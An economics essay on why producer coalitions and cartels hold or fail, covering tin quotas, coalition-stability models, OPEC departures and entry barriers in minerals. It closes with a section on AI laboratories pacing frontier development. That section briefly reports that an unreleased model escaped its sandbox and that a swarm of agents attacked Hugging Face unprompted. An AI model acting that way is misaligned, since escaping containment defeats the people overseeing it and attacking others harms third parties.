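The six producing members and Bolivia had already formed the Association of Tin Producing Countries in 1983. It had no buffer stock and did not guarantee a price. In March 1987 it began setting annual export quotas, and Brazil and China agreed to observe them without joining.

At first, stocks left over from the collapse fell from 73,000 tonnes to less than half that, and by April 1989 the price had recovered to $10,297. The quotas were only part of the reason. Low prices had closed hundreds of mines in Malaysia and Thailand, and buyers used about 45,000 tonnes more than producers supplied between 1986 and 1988. Brazil's output roughly doubled between 1985 and 1989, so its cooperation cannot have limited its production much.

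The higher price then encouraged mines to expand again. Stocks rose by 10,000 tonnes in the year to February 1990. Rogers identifies smuggling, especially from Brazil, as a major problem in enforcing the quotas. Thoburn, in *The tin industry since the collapse of the International Tin Agreement*, also found that sales from Brazil and China did much to make the quotas ineffective. In October 1993 tin fell to a record low of $4,375.

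By then Paranapanema had begun to hold back on its own. It cut output from 16,000 tonnes in 1992 to 13,000 in 1993 and planned only 7,000 for 1994. UNCTAD suggests that the company may have realised that large volumes were against its own interest. It had become big enough to affect the price, so, unlike a small mine, it gained from its own restraint. The independent miners (*garimpeiros*) who worked the large Bom Futuro deposit had no such reason to hold back. They paid no taxes and had some of the lowest costs in the world.

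China formally joined the association in April 1994 and accepted an export quota of 20,000 tonnes for that year. It had exported 36,268 tonnes of tin metal in 1993, so the quota required a cut of about 45 per cent. China exceeded the quota in 1994. In 1995 it had the same quota but exported 44,400 tonnes, more than twice the limit, according to Wright's *Tin*, a review for the Canadian government. That was 22 per cent more than it had exported in 1993, before it joined.

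The Chinese government had issued export licences more selectively and tried to curb smuggling. Tin was also more expensive in China than in London, which should have kept more of it at home. Exports still rose, which suggests that the government had limited control over the people selling the tin. The association responded by giving China a quota of 12,500 tonnes for the first half of 1996, an annual rate only a quarter higher than before and still far below China's actual sales.

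China's record shows how hard it is to set terms for an outsider. A quota equal to its existing sales would have stopped further growth but taken no tin off the market. The lower quota would have removed 16,000 tonnes a year, but only if China gave up those sales and could make its exporters comply. The association had no effective way to compel China. Some members had begun calling for an end to the scheme because they thought it did little to reduce stocks.

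Membership still had some value. It gave China a published limit that other members could hold it to, and it made later bargaining possible. But the group's share of output became a poor measure of its restraint. Brazil agreed to join in 1996, which would bring the association's share of world production to 70 per cent. That was close to the Sixth Agreement members' 1980 share of production outside the Soviet Union and China. But much of the 70 per cent belonged to China, which had just exported more than twice its quota.

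Meanwhile Peru, which did not belong to the association and had no quota, had become a large new producer. It mined 1,100 tonnes in 1980 and 20,000 in 1994, all from one company, Minsur, which planned to raise output to 22,000 in 1995 and was building its own smelter.

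## Why producers join, stay out or leave

Brazil's tin miners sold at the Council's supported price without cutting output, so they gained more from the restraint than its members did. Producers still join such agreements, and some stay for decades, partly because leaving weakens the restraint they profit from. The price may then fall far enough to cancel the gain from leaving.

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, made this comparison precise. A coalition is a group of producers that restrains output together. It is stable if no member would earn more by leaving and no outsider would earn more by joining, allowing for the price change that the move itself would cause.

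In a dominant-firm model with identical firms whose cost per extra unit rises with output, everyone sells at the same price. An outsider expands until its last unit costs as much as it sells for, while a member stops earlier, so the outsider always earns more. The economist George Stigler made the same point about mergers in 1950, writing that a merger's promoter can expect from other firms "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

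Members still earn more than they would without the coalition. D'Aspremont and colleagues prove that a stable coalition always exists when the number of firms is finite. In their worked example it has exactly three firms, whether the industry has four firms or four hundred. In an industry of ten, those three raise the price by only about 2 per cent, whereas all ten would raise it by a third. If a fourth firm joined, the price would rise a little more, but not enough to make up for the output that firm gave up.

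When each firm is too small for its exit to affect the price, no coalition is stable. American shale companies are nearly that small, so none of them would lose anything noticeable by ignoring a quota.

### Five firms

The incentives are easier to see in an industry of five firms that produce at no cost and sell at a price of 1 − Q, where Q is their total output. Each firm chooses its own output, taking the others' output as given (Cournot competition). A seller's most profitable output then equals the price, so with N separate sellers the price is 1/(N + 1), and each sells 1/(N + 1) and earns 1/(N + 1)².

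Five firms acting alone earn 1/36 each. If three of them restrain output together and split the profit, they count as one seller, so the market has three sellers instead of five. Each seller earns 1/16, and each of the three members gets a third of that, or 1/48. The dollar figures in the table scale these profits so that 1/36 equals $100 million.

| Firms restraining together | Price | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
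|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 | – | 1/36 ($100m) |
| Two | 1/5 | 1/50 ($72m) | 1/25 ($144m) |
| Three | 1/4 | 1/48 ($75m) | 1/16 ($225m) |
| Four | 1/3 | 1/36 ($100m) | 1/9 ($400m) |
| Five | 1/2 | 1/20 ($180m) | – |

Three firms lose by restraining output because the other two each expand from 1/6 to 1/4, replacing two thirds of the members' cut. If the outsiders had kept their output unchanged, each member would have earned about $133 million. If four firms restrain output, they exactly break even, while the fifth doubles its output and quadruples its profit.

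When all five producers restrain output together, each earns $180 million, 80 per cent more than when each acts alone. But if one leaves while the other four keep restraining output, it earns $400 million. Any of the remaining four would also gain by leaving, earning $225 million instead of $100 million. The same is true of groups of three and two, so no coalition in this industry is stable.

Salant, Switzer and Reynolds worked out the general rule in *Losses from Merger* (1980; journal version 1983). If k out of n identical firms combine, they gain only when (n + 1)² > k(n − k + 2)². The share of firms that must combine to break even is lowest, at 80 per cent, in an industry of five. In an industry of 100, at least 92 firms would have to combine to gain.

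The rule holds only if firms are identical, demand is a straight line, cost per unit is constant and outsiders can expand without limit. It also requires that members choose their output without considering how outsiders will respond. Salant and colleagues acknowledge the objection that firms clever enough to combine would not be so naive. Members who anticipate the response can always keep their old output, so they never lose by combining, as in the model of d'Aspremont and colleagues. An oil cartel with 40 per cent of the market can also gain because its competitors cannot double their output at no cost.

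These losses also occur outside this simple industry. Salant and colleagues first found them in a computer model of oil extraction with rising costs and limited reserves, with parameters chosen to approximate the world market. Where a coalition causes such losses, its members would all be better off if it broke up, although, as Salant and colleagues point out, people usually assume that a member's defection hurts the others.

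### Few sellers and many

Members can do better if they commit to quotas before outsiders choose their output. Selten (1973), in *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition*, studied the same kind of market in three stages. First, each firm decides whether to take part in talks, without knowing the others' decisions. Participants can then agree on binding quotas. Finally, all firms choose their output, knowing the quotas.

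If all but one of the firms take part, the members will set a joint quota of 1/2, and the outsider can no longer push them into cutting further, as it could in the table. The outsider's best output is 1/4, which gives a price of 1/4 and a profit of 1/16, or $225 million on the same scale. If every firm takes part, they share a profit of 1/4, so each of n firms gets 1/(4n). With four firms that is also 1/16, so none of them gains by staying out, but with five it is only 1/20, so staying out is more profitable.

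The subtitle of Selten's paper describes a market "where 4 are few and 6 are many". With up to four firms, the model's solution is a coalition of all of them. With five, the probability that any effective coalition forms is about 22 per cent, and with six or more it is about 1 per cent or less.

Four of the five firms could still gain by restricting output together. Each would earn 1/32, about $112 million, instead of the $100 million it earns alone. None of the four would want to leave, because the remaining three could not gain from a quota and the restraint would collapse. Selten nevertheless thinks the firms may fail to form such a group, because no firm has more reason than any other to accept $112 million while the fifth earns $225 million. His solution treats all firms alike, so each joins with a probability of about 53 per cent, and usually too few join.

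Selten also assumes that nobody can break a quota. This is too favorable to cartels, since OPEC members have repeatedly exceeded theirs. On the other hand, governments can see who has already joined, and they decide again every year, which should make agreement easier than in his model. Producers also differ greatly in size. A very large producer knows that the price would fall sharply if it stopped restraining output, so it has more reason to stay than a small one.

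### Enlarging the group

In the model of d'Aspremont and colleagues, each member earns more as the coalition grows, so members always want some outsiders to join. Russia and the nine other producers that joined forces with OPEC in 2016 had little to lose by doing so, because OPEC had stopped supporting the price two years earlier, leaving no restraint for them to profit from. If OPEC had been cutting alone, they might well have stayed out.

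Enlargement gave the group a larger share of the market, but it also gave more governments a say in each decision. The model leaves out this drawback, because its identical firms accept identical quotas without bargaining. In OPEC+, each country's quota depends partly on its baseline, an estimate of how much oil it can produce. Every new member adds a baseline that the others have to accept.

These disputes have already slowed the group down. In June 2023 it lowered the 2024 targets of nine of its 23 countries, and Angola and Nigeria objected, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Angola to leave OPEC in 2024* (2023). For 2027 the group commissioned its first review of members' production capacity. Mint reported that Iraq objected to an estimate of 4.9 million barrels a day as too low, and that Kazakhstan, which had joined alongside Russia, said the same of its own figure.

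At their meeting on 29 November 2026, ministers endorsed the assessments as a reference for the 2027 baselines but put off the decision on output until June, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Some countries will first hold further talks with the consultants. A higher baseline usually means a higher quota, so every government has a reason to argue for a large figure, and the consultants' assessments can settle the dispute only if governments accept them.

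### Angola and the Emirates leave

A country that leaves can sell its unused capacity, but it gets a lower price for the oil it was already selling. Angola had little to gain or lose by leaving. It produced about 1.1 million barrels a day, 4 per cent of OPEC's total, and had been unable to fill its quota since 2019, according to Oil and Gas Investor. Membership therefore did little to limit its output until OPEC cut that quota by 350,000 barrels a day in November 2023, as Mitchell and Griffin (2023) reported for S&P Global.

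Angola left OPEC on 1 January 2024. Its oil minister had said that staying would force the country to cut production and that it gained nothing from membership, according to DW. The exit brought little extra oil to the market because Angola had no idle wells to open. Angola still benefits from anything the remaining members do to support the price.

The United Arab Emirates had much more to gain. Before the war with Iran it was pumping about 3.6 million barrels a day and claimed a capacity of 4.85 million, according to an analyst quoted in Rigzone's *UAE Withdraws from OPEC, OPEC+*. About a quarter of its capacity was idle, and it planned to raise capacity to 5 million by 2027. Such a government pays for new wells that earn nothing while its quota stays the same. Each new investment makes leaving more attractive, because the country could sell the extra oil as soon as it left.

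If the Emirates had used all its pre-war capacity, it would have added about 1.5 per cent to world crude output. If the remaining members had kept their output unchanged, the price would have fallen by about 3 per cent with the elasticities that Golombek and colleagues estimated, and by about 10 per cent with short-run elasticities of 0.1 for both demand and outside supply. The Emirates would have sold 35 per cent more oil, so its revenue would have risen by roughly 30 per cent in the first case and 20 per cent in the second.

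The price would have to fall by 26 per cent to wipe out that gain. The Emirates' own oil could not lower the price that much, but the other members could if they responded by abandoning their cuts, as Saudi Arabia did in 1985. The war probably made that response less likely. With the Strait of Hormuz nearly closed, the Emirates' neighbours could not export enough to start a price war, and the oil price did not react to the announcement, according to Michigan Public's *The United Arab Emirates is quitting OPEC oil cartel* (2026).

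Friction between Saudi Arabia and the Emirates went beyond quotas, as they had backed opposing forces in Yemen and were competing for foreign investment. Still, their quarrel over output had gone on for years and sometimes delayed OPEC meetings. In its exit statement, the Emirati government cited a review of its "current and future capacity" and spoke of the "even greater sacrifices" it had made as a member, as quoted in Aletihad's *UAE announces decision to exit OPEC and OPEC+* (2026).

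It is hard to tell how much leaving OPEC has affected the Emirates' output. The International Energy Agency expected the country to have produced 4.4 million barrels a day in September, well above the 3.9 million in OPEC's figures, according to MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC*. An analyst at Rystad Energy thought that leaving had clearly helped. Richard Bronze of Energy Aspects attributed the increase mainly to the country's willingness to take risks and restart exports before its neighbours did. His explanation fits with most of the remaining Gulf members pumping less than their quotas allowed, since quotas were not holding them back. The effect of the exit will be clearer once the strait reopens fully.

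Iraq may be the next to leave, although its government has given mixed signals. In June 2026 an oil ministry spokesman said that Iraq would decide whether to stay or withdraw if OPEC did not raise its quota, according to Shafaq News' *Iraq Oil Ministry warns of OPEC exit over production quota*. The ministry then denied making any threat (Avcioglu, 2026, *Iraqi Oil Ministry denies reports of potential OPEC exit*). The ministry argued that wars and embargoes over more than 40 years had held Iraq's output down and that its quota should allow for this. The other members can raise Iraq's quota only by accepting a lower price or smaller quotas of their own.

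### Keeping producers in

One remedy is a minimum-participation clause, under which an agreement takes effect only when enough producers have signed. Suppose the five firms in the table agree that nobody will restrain output unless all of them do. A firm that refuses to sign then earns $100 million instead of $400 million, while signing earns it $180 million, so every firm does best by signing.

Such a clause is weak because the other firms may not stick to it. If one firm refuses to join, the other four must either give up or go ahead without it. In the simple version of the example, they earn $100 million either way. If they can commit first, as in Selten's model, they earn about $112 million by going ahead. The fifth firm can foresee this, so it stays out and waits for them to drop the condition.

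If an agreement takes effect only once enough participants have joined, and the others enforce that condition, the last signatories have a great deal of bargaining power. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed ratification by industrial countries that produced 55 per cent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States refused, the protocol could not reach that threshold without Russia, which did not ratify until 2004.

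Some treaties apply the same principle to breaches. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a chapter of a study for the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), describes an agreement that any signatory can end for everyone if another breaks its rules and they cannot agree on a remedy. Because all would lose if the agreement ended, each has a strong reason to comply, but one angry government can destroy the whole agreement.

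Members can also pay outsiders to join. When four of the five firms restrain output, the industry earns $800 million, and when all five do, it earns $900 million. The four could therefore pay the fifth slightly more than the $400 million it earns outside and still keep almost $125 million each, compared with $100 million before. But every member would then rather be the firm that holds out for $400 million.

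Payments from the other members might have kept the Emirates in. Using short-run elasticities, the others would have lost about five times as much revenue from its exit as it gained. Using long-run elasticities, the loss and the gain are about equal, so there would have been little to bargain over. An earlier chapter of the FAO study notes that compensation also creates a free-riding problem, since each contributor would prefer the others to provide the money. In oil, members usually offer a larger quota instead of cash, but a concession to the Emirates would have encouraged Iraq and Kazakhstan to ask for the same.

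A third remedy is to penalise producers who stay out. A large enough penalty makes joining the best choice whatever the others do, but a government can ignore a ruling against it, and an outsider has not agreed to any penalty. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) therefore studies treaties that work without a third party to enforce them. In its simplest model, the only punishment is that the remaining signatories cut pollution by less when one of them leaves.

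The FAO study uses an example of ten identical countries that reduce pollution. Each gains 10 from every unit that any country removes, and the cost of its own reductions rises steeply. Signatories choose the reductions that are best for them as a group, so each reduces more as the group grows. If one of four signatories leaves, the total reduction falls from 880 units to 640. The leaver loses 2,400 in benefits but saves 3,000 in costs, so it is better off leaving. If one of three leaves, it loses 1,600 in benefits and saves 1,600 in costs, so it has no reason to leave.

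A treaty in this example therefore keeps at most three of the ten countries. A three-country treaty raises the world's net benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation. An outside penalty could keep all ten in the treaty, but it would have to cost a lone outsider at least 12,600, compared with the 20,000 each country earns in the full agreement. The study finds that the problem generally gets worse with more countries, because one country's departure then harms the others too little to provoke much of a response.

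Environmental treaties can sometimes penalize countries that do not sign, for example by restricting trade with them. Oil producers would need the countries that buy their oil to help impose such a penalty, but those countries want outsiders to produce as much as possible. The members' remaining option is a price war, which failed to drive out the shale companies after 2014.

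## What keeps a fringe small: barriers to entry in minerals

Members of an agreement have less need to bargain with outsiders, or start price wars against them, if hardly any outsiders can produce. A barrier to entry is a cost or bottleneck that keeps newcomers out even when entry would otherwise be profitable. Economists disagree about what counts as one, and the money a mining company has to spend before it sells anything is a barrier under only one of the two main definitions.

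### Bain and Stigler

Joe Bain (1956) defined a barrier to entry as the extent to which established sellers can keep their prices above the competitive level without attracting new firms. George Stigler (1968) defined it as a cost that newcomers have to pay and established firms do not. McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, found American courts using both definitions. One court treated the need for large capital outlays as a barrier, while another followed Stigler and concluded that the insurance industry had no barriers.

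*Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (Schmalensee, 2004) gives a model in which the two definitions conflict. The model depends on sunk cost, which is money that a company cannot recover by closing down. Suppose that opening a mine costs $500 million, all of it sunk, and that running it costs nothing. A single mine would earn $900 million over its life. Two competing mines would earn $400 million each, because the extra output lowers the price, and three would earn $225 million each. The first company to open a mine makes a profit of $400 million. No other company follows, because a second mine would lose $100 million.

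Bain would see a barrier here because the owner can charge a monopoly price indefinitely, but Stigler would not, because the owner paid the same $500 million that a newcomer would.

Bain's definition is more useful to a group that wants to know whether outsiders will undo its restraint, because a newcomer's decision depends on what it has to spend now, whatever the established producer once paid. If the cost of opening a mine fell to $200 million, two newcomers would enter even if the first owner had paid only $50 million, a case in which Stigler would find a barrier.

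Both definitions concern the long run, so neither covers a barrier that only delays entry. McAfee and Mialon therefore call a cost that delays entry an "antitrust" barrier. Delay matters to output restraint because members gain from ten years of high prices even if competitors arrive in the eleventh.

Mining has four common barriers to entry. Good deposits are scarce, and a newcomer left with poorer ones pays more to produce each tonne, which both Bain and Stigler would call a barrier. Mines have large sunk costs, and they take years to build, as offshore oil fields did in the 1970s. Established producers may also control a bottleneck, a stage such as processing or marketing that output must pass through to reach buyers.

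### Diamonds: a single sales channel

For most of the twentieth century De Beers, a South African company, sold about three quarters of the world's rough diamonds, many of them from other companies' mines. It marketed Soviet diamonds from around 1963 and those of Australia's Argyle mine from 1983, and it ran buying offices in African countries where small-scale miners dug for stones. Marketing was the bottleneck, since a producer that wanted a steady buyer had to sell through De Beers.

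Diamond deposits were not scarce enough to protect De Beers from new producers. The Argyle mine alone produced more than 40 million carats a year, almost a third of the world's diamonds by volume, according to *A Brief History of De Beers*. Many of its stones were small and of low quality, so its share by value was lower.

Producers who sold through De Beers's channel also had to sell it less when it restricted supply. In the 1990s De Beers cut the quotas it bought from them by 15 per cent, according to the jewellery magazine JCK, while Russia was selling some of its diamonds elsewhere. Gary Ralfe, a De Beers director, complained that these sales "make a mockery" of the system. Rio Tinto, which operated Argyle, then left the channel to sell its own stones.

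New mines in Canada added to the pressure. Companies found large deposits there in the early 1990s, and production began at the Ekati mine in 1998 and at Diavik in 2003, according to MID Diamonds, a trade site. Going from discovery to production therefore took very roughly seven to twelve years. Russia and Argyle were already producing, so they became outsiders as soon as they found other buyers.

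De Beers tried to keep control by buying outside stones at a premium. Like the tin council's price floor, this rewarded producers for staying out. In June 2000 the company officially gave up, stopped stockpiling, and sold billions of dollars' worth of excess diamonds over the next few years. About a decade later JCK put De Beers' share of world production at 40 per cent, compared with its earlier market share of 70 to 80 per cent. The older figure included stones bought from other producers, so the share from De Beers' own mines fell less than the comparison suggests.

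Competition was only one cause. A campaign against diamonds that financed African wars led De Beers to close buying offices from 1999, and regulators broke up its arrangement with Alrosa, the main Russian producer. Alrosa soon produced more than De Beers, but the two often made similar supply and pricing decisions, which Rubel & Ménasché's *Five Major Suppliers Push Rough Supply into Uncharted Territory* describes as a degree of tacit control. An outsider as large as Alrosa gains from limiting its own output, as Brazil's biggest tin company found.

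Laboratory-grown diamonds have since bypassed both the mines and the sales channel. De Beers began selling them in 2018, aiming at buyers concerned about sustainability, and left that business in 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that the cheaper stones had drawn away some of De Beers's customers. The finance director of its parent company, Anglo American, argued that further price falls would separate the markets for mined and laboratory-grown diamonds. That may happen for engagement rings, but Anglo American, as a seller of mined diamonds, would also hope for that outcome.

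### Rare earths: mines without refineries

Rare earths are 17 metals used in powerful magnets, electric cars and weapons. In 2010 China mined well over 90 per cent of the world's supply and cut its export quotas by about 40 per cent. Prices multiplied within a year, which helped finance two mines outside China: Mount Weld in Australia, and Mountain Pass in California, idle since 2002. Geologists already knew both deposits, so the owners needed only about three years to start selling.

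By then prices had collapsed. Molycorp, which owned Mountain Pass, filed for bankruptcy in 2015, the year China abandoned its quotas after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. Mountain Pass later reopened under a new owner, MP Materials.

In 2025 China mined 270,000 tonnes of rare earths, the United States 51,000 and Australia 29,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*. Light Metal Age gives a world total of 390,000 tonnes, so China's share was about 69 per cent.

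China's share of processing is higher. Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar* (2025), a Turkish newspaper article, puts it at 85 per cent of world capacity, and some estimates exceed 90 per cent. Rare earths occur together and are chemically very similar, so separating them can take hundreds of steps, and the process leaves hazardous waste. Chinese companies had the plants, the engineers and magnet-making customers nearby. For years the reopened American mine at Mountain Pass sent its partly processed ore to China, so it did little to reduce dependence on Chinese refineries.

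In 2023 China banned the export of its processing and refining technology. A newcomer now has to develop methods that Chinese companies already have, which is a barrier to entry even by Stigler's narrow definition.

China restricted exports of seven rare earths in April 2025 and widened the controls that October. It suspended the October rules a month later and has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China also extended by two months its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the general licensing requirements remain, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

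These short extensions may discourage competitors more than a permanent ban would. McAfee and Mialon explain that a company facing a large sunk cost and temporary uncertainty has a reason to wait, since it cannot undo the investment if conditions turn out badly. Anyone who builds a refinery outside China has to guess whether China will be restricting supplies when the refinery opens, and Molycorp's investors guessed wrong.

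The immediate response has been small. In June 2026 S&P Global published forecasts that output at MP Materials would fall from 51,000 to 48,000 tonnes this year, while output at Lynas, which mines Mount Weld, would rise from 12,000 to 16,000. Together they would add 1,000 tonnes, compared with 8,000 from China Northern Rare Earth, the largest producer. The figures mix partly processed ore with finished oxides, so they could miss some progress in refining outside China.

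### Cobalt: a by-product of nickel

The Democratic Republic of the Congo produced 51 per cent of the world's cobalt in 2015 and 76 per cent in 2024, according to IISD's *Commodity Profile Cobalt* (2026). Growing supply helped push the price of this battery metal so low that by February 2025 some sellers were receiving no more than their costs. Congo banned all cobalt exports that month. In October it replaced the ban with quotas, which allow at most 96,600 tonnes a year in 2026 and 2027. That is 48 per cent of its 2024 production, according to S&P Global's *Congo's export quotas squeeze cobalt supply as Indonesia's ramps up* (2025).

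Indonesia had already become the second-largest cobalt producer. It mined 926 tonnes in 2020 and 38,324 in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Proposed cobalt reclassification, royalties threaten Indonesian ramp-up* (2026). Other estimates for 2025 are a few thousand tonnes higher.

The growth came from a change in nickel processing. Nickel miners used to throw away limonite, a layer of ore that contains more cobalt than the layer beneath it. New Indonesian plants treat limonite with acid at high pressure and extract both metals. The Cobalt Institute's *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026) says that cheap Chinese capital helped these plants get built quickly, and that Indonesia's 2020 ban on exporting nickel ore encouraged companies to refine it there.

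Congo's restraint therefore did not cause most of this entry. The increase in 2025 came from plants that had opened in 2024, before the ban, and were built mainly for nickel. Their cobalt would have reached the market anyway, as Soviet oil would have in the 1970s. A higher cobalt price gives the plants extra income, but a low price does little to make them close.

Congo exported only about 41,000 tonnes in 2025, all before the ban. Indonesia produced 42,500 tonnes and the remaining countries 38,000, so Congo supplied about a third of the newly mined cobalt that reached the world market. Congo's share of mining fell only from 77 to 73 per cent. Its cobalt is mined with copper, which was expensive, so companies kept digging and stored much of the cobalt. The tin council had to borrow to hold its surplus, whereas Congo left mining companies to hold theirs.

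The price of cobalt hydroxide, the form Congo mostly exports, more than quadrupled during 2025. Cobalt averaged about $55,900 a tonne in June 2026 but had fallen to about $33,500 by late November, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026). Congo had exported 61,440 tonnes in the first nine months of the year, less than its annual quota allowed for that period. Its regulator blamed weaker consumption, rising stocks, speculation and oversupply, as Africanews' *La RDC suspend les exportations de cobalt à compter du 30 novembre* (2026) reported. On 30 November Congo suspended all exports again and promised a review after four months.

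Outside mines account for only part of the fall. The price agency SMM expects Indonesia to produce about 59,800 tonnes in 2026, roughly 25,000 more than the US Geological Survey's estimate for 2024. That increase is about a quarter of the 104,000 tonnes a year that Congo's quota was meant to hold back. Indonesia's product also contains too much nickel for some processes that use Congolese cobalt, according to Argus Media.

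Buyers can also use less cobalt, or none. Ewing (2026) notes in *Cobalt*, a US Geological Survey summary, that battery makers were reducing the amount of cobalt they used and that cobalt-free batteries made with iron and phosphorus already had a significant share of the Chinese market. The Cobalt Institute warned early in 2026 that tight supply could destroy demand by 2027. Some of the drop in consumption may be temporary, since buyers who stocked up during the shortage have less need to order now.

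Indonesia's expansion also faces limits. Its government cut the nickel ore quota from 379 million tonnes in 2025 to between 260 and 270 million in 2026, according to Reuters' *Indonesian nickel miner group says 2026 production quota additions to be granted* (2026). Less ore means less by-product cobalt, so the cut could help Congo in the cobalt market. The acid plants also need sulphur, three quarters of which normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz.

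### Getting past a barrier, or round it

| | Diamonds | Rare earths | Cobalt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrainer | De Beers | China | Congo |
| Share before | 70–80% of sales | over 90% of mining (2010) | 77% of mining (2024) |
| Share after | 40% of production (about 2010) | 69% of mining, about 85% of processing (2025) | 73% of mining (2025) |
| Time to enter | about 7–12 years for new mines | about 3 years for mines | about 5 years, begun before the restraint |
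| Barrier that gave way | control of marketing | sunk cost of mines | scarcity of suitable ore |

In each case, the high prices that came from restricting output helped competitors. De Beers paid outsiders a premium, and the prices created by China's rare earth quotas financed the mines at Mount Weld and Mountain Pass. High cobalt prices gave battery makers a reason to use other materials and gave Indonesian nickel companies extra revenue from plants they were building anyway.

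A high price does not always last long enough for a newcomer to recover its investment. Shale companies could stop drilling when oil fell and resume when it recovered, but a bankrupt mine owner may lose everything. A producer that restrains output can therefore keep competitors small if it is able to bring the price down quickly, even if the price does not stay low for long. A price fall can have the same effect when no producer intends it. Rare earth prices, for example, fell partly because users had found ways to manage with less.

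Substitutes avoid the barriers to mining the mineral they replace. A laboratory can grow diamonds without a deposit, and a battery made without cobalt does not depend on supply from Congo or Indonesia. The cost of developing a substitute is also sunk, so buyers who have redesigned a product may not switch back when the mineral's price falls.

Control of a bottleneck lasts longest when newcomers cannot easily build an alternative. Large diamond producers could sell their own stones by hiring sales staff and running auctions, but mining companies outside China have spent fifteen years trying to replace the country's rare earth refining. Congo has no similar control over cobalt once it leaves the mine. China refines 79 per cent of the world's cobalt, and its refiners can also buy from Indonesia.

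## AI laboratories outside a pause or slowdown

Chinese refiners short of Congolese cobalt can turn to Indonesia, but Chinese AI laboratories would find American models harder to replace. These laboratories train their models partly on text that American models produce, and they adopt methods that American laboratories have already tried. If the American companies slow down, the Chinese laboratories may therefore slow down too, whereas oil producers outside OPEC do not depend on its members in this way.

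Other outsiders are nearly as advanced as the leaders and do their own research. Google, for example, could use a rival's delay to move ahead. The effect of restraint on an outsider therefore depends on how far it trails the leaders and how much it relies on their research.

### Who has slowed down

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling on governments to pace frontier development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues were not certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the drawbacks. They preferred to decide in advance how much automation of AI research would be dangerous, and to give companies that passed that point incentives to move resources to safer work.

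OpenAI paused some of its work twice in the following months. In August an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated computing environment where it was running. OpenAI halted frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

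That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He proposed that developers in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, but warned that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competitors who agree to restrict output normally risk breaking antitrust law.

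Anthropic went further on 30 November. Besides delaying pretraining, it has paused the general release of new frontier models. It will also wait 14 days before it uses any new model that advances the frontier for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He says no security incident prompted the pretraining delay, and that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

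Some critics thought a 14-day wait per generation was far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed that once self-improvement took off, AI would need six more generations to reach the levels he fears. Waiting 14 days for each would add only 84 days.

Outsiders also cannot check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It still argues that there was some delay, because Anthropic disclosed one of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, independently assess its safety practices, which could eventually give competitors better evidence.

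OpenAI has described the same difficulty. According to the Free Press Journal, the company says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. For now they favour basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its model.

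### Google, Meta, xAI and Beijing

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google employee, said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

Releases are weak evidence of how fast a company is working now, because a new model reflects earlier training. Anthropic released two models on 9 November, after it had decided to delay its next one. Still, nothing that Anthropic or OpenAI has adopted binds Google, Meta or Elon Musk's xAI. All five companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, but it is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside auditors, not the speed of development.

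Amodei's proposed law would extend the restraint to American outsiders by imposing the same waiting period on every frontier developer under US jurisdiction. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, objects that such rules let incumbents write the terms and shut out newcomers. His objection is strongest if the rules also burden small newcomers, but a waiting period that applies only to models advancing the frontier would mostly delay the incumbents.

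After a state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help each government learn of the other's accidents, but it does not commit Chinese developers to slow down. A shortage of chips may be slowing some of them anyway. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly postponed releases because it cannot rent enough advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

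The usual American argument against restraint is that China would catch up. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead" and that every month therefore counted (quoted in 80,000 Hours, *China's AI runs on American chips*).

### What rivals gain by carrying on

When some oil producers cut output, outside producers gain even if they do nothing, because the price rises. Delaying an AI model may not change competitors' prices, but they gain if they attract customers, staff or investment that would otherwise have gone to the company that waited.

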